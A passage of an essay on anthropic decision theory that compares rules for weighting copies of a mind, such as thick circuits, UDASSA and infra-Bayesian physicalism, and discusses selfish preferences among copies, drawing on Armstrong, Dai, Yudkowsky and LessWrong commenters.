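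It is also hard to say exactly where the change occurs. The two layers of a computer might each be able to run alone while they are still touching. Two separate computers might compare their states every second and destroy themselves if the states differed, and it is unclear whether such computers would count as one instance or two. Bostrom's fractional quantities would make the change gradual, with the price rising from 0.50 to 0.67 as the insulation leaked less.

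Counting complete sets of working parts removes the jump but makes thickness valuable in itself. Wires thick enough to be cut into ten circuits would raise the price to 0.91, and running a happy program on a bulky machine would be better than running it on a slim one.

#### Each distinct computation once

If identical computations count once, the thick circuit has a weight of 1 whether or not anyone cuts it. The two people in the incubator also have a combined weight of 1, provided that they are in exactly the same state. Bostrom called this view Unification and rejected it because it implies that duplicating a painful experience adds no pain. The rule is also sensitive to trivial differences. If a fly buzzes in one of the incubator's rooms before the offer, the two people are no longer running the same computation, and the price for an agent that adds up distinct computations rises from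 0.50 to 0.67.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives a mathematical theory in which value depends on which computations the physical world runs. The theory avoids this jump by not adding at all. Its agent holds hypotheses that jointly describe the results of computations and the state of the physical world. The agent is "infra-Bayesian" because it represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prepares for the worst distribution in the set.

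The theory determines which computations run by applying an operation called the bridge transform to a hypothesis. In the simplest case, there is one program that can return 0 or 1. If the hypothesis predicts the same physical outcomes for both results, nothing in the world shows that the program is running. If the predicted outcomes never overlap, the result can be inferred from the physical outcome, so the program must be running. Partial overlap limits the probability that the program isn't running. In the thick-circuit case, the arm moves only if the program returns "buy", so the program runs whether the wires are thin or thick. A second working half doesn't affect this, because the theory only determines whether a computation runs, not how many times.

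For an agent that cares about its own program's experiences, Kosoy and Appel let the best-off copy determine the value of an outcome. Both sides of a thick wire have the same experience, so the agent pays up to 0.50 for the coupon, just as it would if it counted each distinct computation once. The two rules can value an outcome differently when copies fare differently. Suppose that, after cutting the wires, the engineers can give 6 units of pleasure to each half, or 7 units to one half and 10 units of pain to the other. If the agent counts each distinct computation once, the first option is worth 6 and the second −3. Under the best-off rule, the first is worth 6 and the second 7, so the agent chooses the second option, in which one half suffers.

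This follows from what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make an outcome worse. They need the principle because a closer look at the world may always reveal further computations in its small-scale structure, so the theory can establish that some computations are running but cannot rule out any particular one. Under the principle, death is the worst outcome for an agent of this kind, and an additional copy never does harm, however miserable it is.

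Kosoy and Appel find this odd too, since people can easily imagine worlds that they would call worse than nothing. They think the most plausible explanation is that humans are not perfect physicalists and did not need to be in the environment where they evolved. They also allow that something may be wrong with the formalism, or that one should simply accept its consequences. For an agent whose instances may suffer, those consequences are a serious drawback of avoiding the need to count instances in this way. Kosoy and Appel are also unsure how far it is an objective matter which computations the world runs, so some of the doubt about how many instances are running may return as doubt about whether a given computation is running at all.

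#### Ease of description

Dai proposed the remaining rule, UDASSA, in the late 1990s but has since rejected it. The name combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution gives more weight to whatever a short computer program can produce, and each additional binary digit in the program halves the weight. UDASSA weights experiences in this way. Its supporters usually assume that the shortest program for an experience has one part that describes a universe and another that locates the experience within it.

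Suppose the second part uses coordinates. A computer two atoms thick then has two equally short addresses, one for each layer, while a computer one atom thick has one. The thicker computer gets a weight of 2 and a price of 0.67. Cutting the wires moves the layers apart but keeps both addresses, so the price doesn't change and nobody has to determine when a second individual appears.

But the shortest program might instead find the computer once and then follow it through time. It wouldn't have to specify a layer until the layers separated. After the cut, it would need one more digit to specify which half to follow, so each half would have a weight of 1/2 and the total would still be 1. The price is then 0.50 both before and after the cut. On both versions, cutting the wires has no value in itself, which is the rule's main attraction. But the versions differ on the thick circuit as much as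 the two ways of counting physical instances do. Which version is right depends on the programming language, which someone has to choose, and no general method can find the shortest program for a given experience.

UDASSA has an advantage when the expected number of observers is infinite. This happens if there is an endless list of theories, each half as probable as the one before but with a trillion times as many observers. SIA then fails, and so does adding up everyone's welfare. Under UDASSA, observers in distant places need long addresses and so get little weight, and the total weight in any universe is finite.

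Long addresses can also keep the Presumptuous Philosopher from betting heavily on the larger universe. It takes about 40 binary digits to single out one observer from a trillion, and about 120 to single out one from a trillion trillion trillion. If addresses work this way, the trillion trillion philosophers in the larger universe together have about the same weight as the single philosopher in the smaller one, so he bets at even odds. A language in which the philosophers had shorter addresses would give different odds.

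The main problem is that people who are alike in every way that seems to matter can get different weights. If the shortest program picks out the incubator's rooms by number, room 1 takes one binary digit and room 2 takes two, so the person in room 2 counts half as much as the person in room 1. After tails their combined weight is 1.5, and the highest price is 0.60. If the weights are beliefs, a person who woke in one of the rooms should think herself twice as likely to be in room 1 as in room 2, and if they are values, the agent would care twice as much about the person in room 1 because of the number on the door.

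Dai has also pointed out an implication of the coordinate version. Suppose someone is running on a computer two atoms thick, and her keeper offers her a choice between moving to a computer one atom thick and tossing a fair coin that will end her life if it lands heads. The move is certain to halve her weight and the coin toss halves it on average, so on the coordinate version she should be indifferent if her life is good. Almost anyone would choose the move, which she wouldn't notice. If the weight only measures how much she cares, she is free to ignore thickness, but then she needs a different reason for whatever weight she gives to the thick circuit.

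## Selfish preferences among copies

If an agent weights its instances, they all share one goal, but selfish instances do not, because "me" refers to a different individual for each. No single utility function ranks the outcomes for all of them, so a joint policy has nothing to maximise.

Beauty's plans on Sunday don't solve the problem, because Armstrong lets an agent bind her later selves only if they keep her preferences. Selfish copies don't keep them, even when the copies are the same woman on different days. He adds that it isn't obvious that Beauty on Monday would give up one chocolate so that Beauty on Tuesday could have three.

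### Two kinds of selfishness

Even a selfish agent has to care about some future version of herself, because the benefits of a decision come later. Armstrong points out that otherwise she could hardly make decisions at all. But people can disagree about which versions are close enough to count. To compare the possibilities, he labels two otherwise identical women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If a coin lands tails, both exist, but if it lands heads, only one does, and it is equally likely to be either.

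A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so if Snow White exists alone, she doesn't count Snow White's gains or losses as her own. After tails, a psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty also cares only about herself, but after heads she cares about whichever woman exists, because that woman has the same mind. The names come from two accounts of personal identity, one based on continuity of the body and the other on continuity of the mind.

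The table gives the value to Sleeping Beauty of a policy of buying the £1 coupon at price *x*.

| Outcome | Probability | Total utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 1/2 − *x* |
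| Highest price | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The two selfish columns differ only in the case where Snow White exists alone. If Sleeping Beauty regards Snow White's loss as her own, she pays up to 1/2. If she doesn't, she disregards half of the possible losses after heads and pays up to 2/3. She gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each in both cases.

The physically selfish agent will pay up to the same price as the total utilitarian, but her expected gain is half as large. This difference affects how much an agent with mixed motives will pay. An agent who is half total utilitarian and half psychologically selfish pays up to 60p, while one who is half physically and half psychologically selfish pays up to about 57p.

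Now suppose there are *m* labelled women. The machine creates one of them at random after heads and all of them after tails. A given woman has a 1/(2*m*) chance of existing alone after heads, so if she is physically selfish, buying is worth

1/2 × (1 − *x*) − *x*/(2*m*),

and her highest price is *m*/(*m* + 1). With ten women, that is about 91p. The psychologically selfish price is 1/2 for every *m*.

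In the thick-circuit case, a physically selfish agent needs a count of instances, just as a total utilitarian does, if the reward goes to whoever runs on the wires and anyone on the thick wires might have been the one on the thin wires.

Armstrong defends averaging over copies with the example of a person whose mind runs on a computer. She is about to eat a chocolate bar and stub her toe, while the number of computers running the same program rises and falls. He asks whether she should pay for more computers during the chocolate and fewer during the stubbed toe, although she will never notice the difference. An agent who averages over her copies would not pay. A critic replied that Armstrong assumes the extra copies don't matter, which is the point in dispute.

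### Copies that fare differently

The psychologically selfish agent can ignore the number of women in the coupon bet only because they all gain the same amount after tails. If each gains 1 − *x*, their average gain is 1 − *x* however she divides her concern among them, but if their gains differ, the average depends on how she divides it.

Suppose engineers are about to split an agent into two copies, one running on thick wires and one on ordinary wires. The agent can accept an offer under which the thick-circuit copy will lose £3 and the ordinary copy will gain £4. It cares only about its own future, and both copies will continue its mind. If it gives them equal shares of its concern, accepting is worth

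1/2 × (−£3) + 1/2 × £4 = £0.50.

If it gives the thick-circuit copy a double share, because those wires may hold two instances, accepting is worth

2/3 × (−£3) + 1/3 × £4 = −£0.67.

The agent should accept if the thick circuit has less than 4/3 times the ordinary copy's share and refuse if it has more. The total of the copies' gains also depends on how they are weighted. It is £1 with equal weights and −£2 if the thick circuit counts double. If both copies paid into their owner's account, the owner would gain £1 whatever the weights.

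A LessWrong commenter, discussing a mind that runs on wires wide enough to divide, objected to choosing whichever weight makes an offer look attractive. The commenter argued that an agent's idea of what counts as a person is part of how it sees the world, so it can't adjust that idea for convenience, any more than it can change its mind about gravity to jump higher. Like the earlier case for a fixed weight, this argument doesn't help the agent find the right weight.

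### The Anthropic Trilemma

In *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), Yudkowsky describes a way for a selfish agent to win the lottery by copying itself. The agent is a conscious program with a ticket that has a one in a billion chance of winning. It suspends itself just before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies, runs them for ten seconds so that they experience winning, and merges them back into one program. If the ticket loses, the computer restarts the original.

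If each copy counts as a separate possible future, winning has a weight of a trillion times one billionth, or 1,000, and losing has a weight of about 1. The agent should then be about 99.9% sure it will see a winning ticket when it wakes. An outsider should still expect the ticket to lose. In the earlier lottery for a charity, the copies plainly achieved nothing because the agent cared only about the donation. This agent wants to experience winning, so it's harder to say the copies are irrelevant.

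Yudkowsky discusses five responses and isn't satisfied with any of them. The agent could accept that the trick works, which would give it a kind of psychic power that nobody else could detect. Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the agent could instead expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. But anyone who has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen, so this expectation breaks the ordinary rule for combining probabilities over time.

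A more radical response is that nobody continues as herself in any meaningful sense. The person who wakes up tomorrow with my memories would be no more my future self than a stranger. On this view, it makes no sense to care especially about one's own future, and a selfish person could jump off a cliff without fear because somebody else would hit the ground. Yudkowsky doubts that he could do this if he were really selfish.

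The agent could also accept Unification, the view that extra copies add no experience. But this may not stop the trick, because each copy could notice a slightly different detail, giving the copies a trillion different experiences, and then forget it before the merger.

Finally, the agent could borrow a rule from quantum physics, where a branch that splits into a trillion parts keeps the same total weight before and after the parts merge. Such a rule would defeat the trick, but Yudkowsky doesn't know what the equivalent would be for programs, since the number of processors running a mind can go up or down.

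Psychological selfishness has a similar effect to the quantum rule. The agent gives each world a fixed amount of concern and divides it among the copies there, so making a trillion copies doesn't increase the weight of a win. But it can be hard for an agent to keep these preferences once the copies exist.

Armstrong (2011) found this in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* when he applied his own intuitions to the trick. He used SIA and a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning, and measured gains in chocolate bars. Before the draw, he cared about the average welfare of his future copies. Once he was a copy, he would care only about himself, unless he was about to be deleted, in which case he would care about whoever survived.

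Before the draw, the ticket holder wouldn't give up one bar so that the merged survivor could have two if the ticket won, because he would lose a bar for an average return of two millionths of a bar. After the copying, but before he learns the result, the odds under SIA are a million to one that he has won. If someone now offers every copy the same kind of trade, one bar for two if the ticket won, each expects to gain almost a whole bar and accepts. His earlier self would pay to prevent that choice, so a trader can make money from the change. Armstrong concluded that his intuitions were wrong.

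A reader replied that his values hadn't changed and he had only lost information. She compared him to a woman who knows she will soon have a breakdown, during which she will be convinced that she is about to die. The woman expects to turn down a good trade in that state, so she pays someone to make it for her. But her belief during the breakdown is plainly false, whereas according to SIA the copies are right to be nearly certain they have won.

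Another reader objected that an agent who averages over its copies should spend all its money on lottery tickets and arrange to die in any world where the tickets lose. Armstrong answered that this depends on how much the agent values a world containing no copies of it. In the table for Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, such a world has a value of 0. That value doesn't affect the women's decisions, because their choices don't change who exists, but it would matter to an agent that could choose whether to go on existing.

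Averaging can also recommend tricks with copies. In a comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Dai imagines someone who will be tortured in an hour and could first make many copies who won't be. If she makes nine and weights all ten people equally, the torture counts a tenth as much as before. Copies can't make a lottery win more likely for her, but they can reduce the weight of an outcome that is certain. If she is physically selfish and the torturers will take her original body, the copies don't help her.

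Dai notes that UDT doesn't use anticipation, so it avoids Yudkowsky's puzzle. But many human preferences are about what one expects to experience, and he sees no obvious way to translate them into preferences that UDT can use. He considered choosing the translation that would be most successful in evolution, but the answer depends on which part of reality one examines. When someone asked him about the problem twelve years later, he knew of no significant progress.

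### The gnome argument

Armstrong originally held that all selfish agents should pay up to 1/2 for the coupon. The LessWrong user Beluga disputed this in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. Suppose each of the incubator's two cells already contains a gnome before the coin toss. If a human appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome adopts her goals and advises her. After tails a human appears in each cell, but after heads a human appears in only one. The gnome exists either way, so if he sees a human, he should give tails a probability of 2/3 by ordinary updating. He therefore tells a selfish human to pay up to 2/3, and Beluga sees no reason for her to ignore him.

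The same reasoning gives bad advice to altruists. The gnome would tell a total utilitarian to pay up to 4/5 and an average utilitarian up to 2/3, but their best policies are to pay at most 2/3 and 1/2, respectively. According to Beluga, he makes the same mistake as a decider who answers "yea" in Psy-Kosh's problem. A gnome who already shares the altruists' goals should also care about the human in the other cell when his own is empty. If the humans are selfish, a gnome whose cell is empty has nobody to care about, so ignoring that case does no harm.

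In a comment on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, lackofcheese worked out the prices for several preferences, including two that are easy to confuse with ordinary altruism.

| What the human cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| Everyone's total money | 2/3 |
| Everyone's average money | 1/2 |
| Only her own money | 2/3 |
| Everyone's total money, but only in worlds where she exists | 4/5 |
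| Everyone's average money, but only in worlds where she exists | 2/3 |

The price of 4/5 comes from combining EDT with SIA. It is a mistake for an agent who wants the greatest total in every world, but correct for one who stops caring about everybody in worlds where she doesn't exist.

The same comment helps explain why a physically selfish agent bets like a total utilitarian. Her own money equals half of the two women's total money plus half the amount by which she is richer than the other woman. Buying doesn't change that difference on average, because after heads the loss is equally likely to fall on either woman, and after tails both gain the same amount. Buying therefore affects her expected money only through her half of the total, so she will pay up to the same price as the total utilitarian and expects half the gain.

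The gnomes' advice also depends on what a gnome with an empty cell wants. One reply proposed that each gnome adopt the goals of the nearest human. After heads, both gnomes would care about the same person and would advise her to pay up to 1/2. A defender of the original argument can object that these gnomes no longer share the selfish human's goals, because she doesn't care about a world where only the other human exists. But she lacks that concern only if she is physically selfish, so the gnome argument can't settle which kind of selfishness is correct.

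Armstrong later accepted that lackofcheese's refined version of Beluga's argument was sound for one kind of selfish agent. But another kind sees no difference between existing alone in Room 1 and never existing while a perfect copy lives there instead. He suggests that we probably wouldn't treat a friend differently if we learned that she was a perfect copy of a friend who had never existed. In his view, ordinary selfishness determines what to do only when each person has a single future. Both kinds of agent agree in that case, and he thinks it's pointless to ask which is truly selfish in other cases.

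A reader objected that two people who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may still argue about a penguin, and that their argument doesn't prove there is no best answer. This is a fair point against Armstrong's reasoning, but the reader doesn't say what would make one extension of selfishness better than the other.

The dispute leaves a step to complete before UDT can be applied to a selfish agent. Dai had pointed out to Armstrong that the theory can't directly use a preference such as "give me that chocolate bar". Someone must first convert it into a preference that doesn't mention "me", such as "give that chocolate bar to X", where X is a detailed description of a body. The commenter who compared personhood with gravity thought that this conversion would sometimes require anthropic reasoning. For example, filling in the table for Sleeping Beauty and Snow White requires deciding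 which worlds contain her and how much of her concern goes to each woman. If the agent runs on wires that could be divided, the conversion also requires deciding how much weight to give their thickness.

The same commenter warned that a selfish agent who averages over her copies is not an average utilitarian in the usual sense. Suppose two copies each have 10 units of welfare, and killing one would raise the other's welfare to 15. An average utilitarian who counts only survivors approves, because the average rises from 10 to 15. A selfish agent who might turn out to be either copy refuses, because her expected welfare falls from 10 to 1/2 × 15 + 1/2 × 0 = 7.5.

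### Learning which copy one is

Selfish copies who agree on a policy while they can't tell themselves apart may disagree once they can. Dai raised this problem for Armstrong's theory. In the incubator, Room 1 always holds a person, and Room 2 holds one only if the coin lands tails. Suppose the machine tells a woman that she is in Room 1 and offers her a coupon that pays £1 on heads. Armstrong's theory seemed to imply that she should pay up to 50p, the same as before she knew her room. Dai argued that 50p can't be right in both cases.

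A bookmaker could exploit them by selling her the heads coupon for 50p before she knows her room. If she is in Room 1, he buys it back for 50p and she breaks even. If she is in Room 2, the coin must have landed tails, so the coupon is worthless and she loses 50p. With a small side bet on the room number, the bookmaker can make her lose money in either room.

Armstrong replied that when a selfish woman learns her room number, her preferences change along with her information. Beforehand, half of her concern in the tails world is for the woman in Room 2. If she promises to buy the heads coupon at price *x* if she is in Room 1, she expects

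1/2 × (1 − *x*) + 1/2 × 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1/2 − 3*x*/4,

so she should promise to pay up to 2/3. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she cares only about the woman there, and the expected gain falls to 1/2 − *x*. She should then pay no more than 1/2. She can avoid the bookmaker's trap by keeping her promise, but only by acting on preferences she no longer has.

Another objection to the price of 1/2 uses a case without copies. Experimenters gather 100 people and toss a coin. They tell 99 of them the true result and one of them the opposite. You hear "heads". If you are selfish, you should apparently pay up to 99p for a coupon that pays £1 on heads. But suppose you average over everyone who hears "heads". At a price of *x*, the average gain is 1 − *x* if the coin landed heads and the average loss is *x* if it landed tails, so you should pay only 50p, as if you had learned almost nothing from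 a message that is right 99% of the time.

A physically selfish person avoids this result because she considers how often she herself would hear the truth, and she pays up to 99p. A defender of psychological selfishness can reply that the other 99 people aren't copies of you, so you have no reason to average over them. But the objection would still apply if the others were exact copies of you until they heard the message.

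Combining the two kinds of selfishness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone averages over everyone in each world who might be her, but ignores worlds that contain no such person. According to lackofcheese, she pays up to 1/2 for the coupon when she doesn't know whether she is Jack or Roger, the two people the incubator may create. If she learns that she is Jack, she ignores the world where Roger exists alone, which halves the weight of heads, so she pays up to 2/3. The same happens if she learns that she is Roger. Before she learns who she is, she therefore refuses the coupon at 55p, although she knows that she would want it whichever person she is. Armstrong doubted that this was a valid utility function.

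Christiano, who devised the calculator bet, gives a case in which selfish copies have opposed interests. They live in separate but otherwise identical worlds, and each has a button. If copy A presses hers, she loses $1 and copy B gains $2. If copy B presses hers, nothing happens. Before the copies know their letters, each can expect that pressing is worth

1/2 × (−$1) + 1/2 × $2 = $0.50,

so both press. Now suppose they see their letters first. Copy B's choice makes no difference, and copy A has to decide whether she still cares about copy B. If she cares only about people who have made the same observations as she has, she refuses to press.

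Christiano thinks any two agents could gain by agreeing to value each other's welfare. These copies are unusually well placed to do so, because they begin as the same person and it is clear what a fair agreement would be. A fair agreement would be less clear if copy A ran on a thick circuit. If A had twice the other copy's weight, pressing would be worth 2/3 × (−$1) + 1/3 × $2 = 0. If she had any more, the copies should refuse to press even before they see their letters.

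### Possible ways out

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent. Its utility could depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. It could have fixed preferences about the world that include a detailed description of itself. Or it could start by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

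*Where do selfish values come from?* discusses an agent that values its own perceptions and is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants that copy to choose the two units, since it might become the copy that receives them. Afterwards, the copy that chooses takes the single unit for itself. The original would therefore do better by changing its preferences before the copying, and only an agent with fixed preferences would have no reason to change itself.

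An agent could fix its present preferences before it is copied. Only one agent exists at that point, so nobody disagrees about the goal. But the agent still has to decide how much each future copy counts, as it did when it considered losing £3 on the thick circuit and gaining £4 on the ordinary one. It also has to decide which moment's preferences to fix. Dai suggests that a person might instead undo the changes that observation has made to her values. If she returns to the values she had before her first observation, she cares about everyone and is no longer selfish.

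Dai returned to this problem in 2024. He imagined resolving to judge future choices by his present beliefs, even if he didn't adopt UDT until much later. He might then think his fifteen-year-old self would have made the same resolution if he had known about the theory. He could treat it as an accident that he hadn't, and act on the fifteen-year-old's beliefs instead. DiGiovanni replied that a hypothetical earlier self might see a mistake here, but he himself did not. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have such power over them. Dai said he was still in essentially the same position as when he wrote the original post.

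The agent could also remove the word "I" from its preferences. Dai thinks humans can't have started with such preferences, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. A reader of *Where do selfish values come from?* answered that a brain doesn't need one. A computer can store the position of some data in its memory, and that position still leads to the right data if someone moves the whole machine. In the same way, "the person whose brain this is" can pick out an individual without describing her. This works until someone copies the machine. Each copy then has a pointer to its own data, and the conflict returns. A detailed description instead fits both copies, but it doesn't determine how to divide the agent's concern between them.

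Bargaining may help if the copies can pay each other. Suppose the engineers have already split the agent and both copies must agree to the offer. The ordinary copy can give the thick-circuit copy £3.50 of its £4, leaving each 50p better off. They can reach this deal without deciding how much the thick circuit counts, but the count may still affect how they divide their joint gain of £1. If the thick circuit counts as two parties and all parties get equal shares, the thick-circuit copy gets about 67p instead of 50p. Christiano's copies can't make such payments because they live in separate worlds, so they would have to agree before they saw their letters.

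The remaining possibility is to give up selfish preferences. Dai once asked whether they were legitimate or a form of insanity to discard. Armstrong calls selfishness an unstable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have reason to do so. Elsewhere he gives the example of a CDT agent that values its own future versions but no other copies. If it expects to be duplicated, it will want the duplicates to value each other equally, since otherwise they will become rivals and probably all do worse.

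This gives an agent a reason to change itself if it can do so and expects to be copied. It doesn't prove that selfishness is incoherent for people who are never copied. An unstable preference can also be less self-destructive than a stable one. Armstrong's extreme example of a stable preference is someone who regards herself at every moment as a different person whom she doesn't value. She will soon die, but by her own standards nothing has gone wrong. An agent that learns to value all its copies equally still has to count them. If it is offered the £3 loss and the £4 gain, it has to decide whether the thick circuit is one copy or two.
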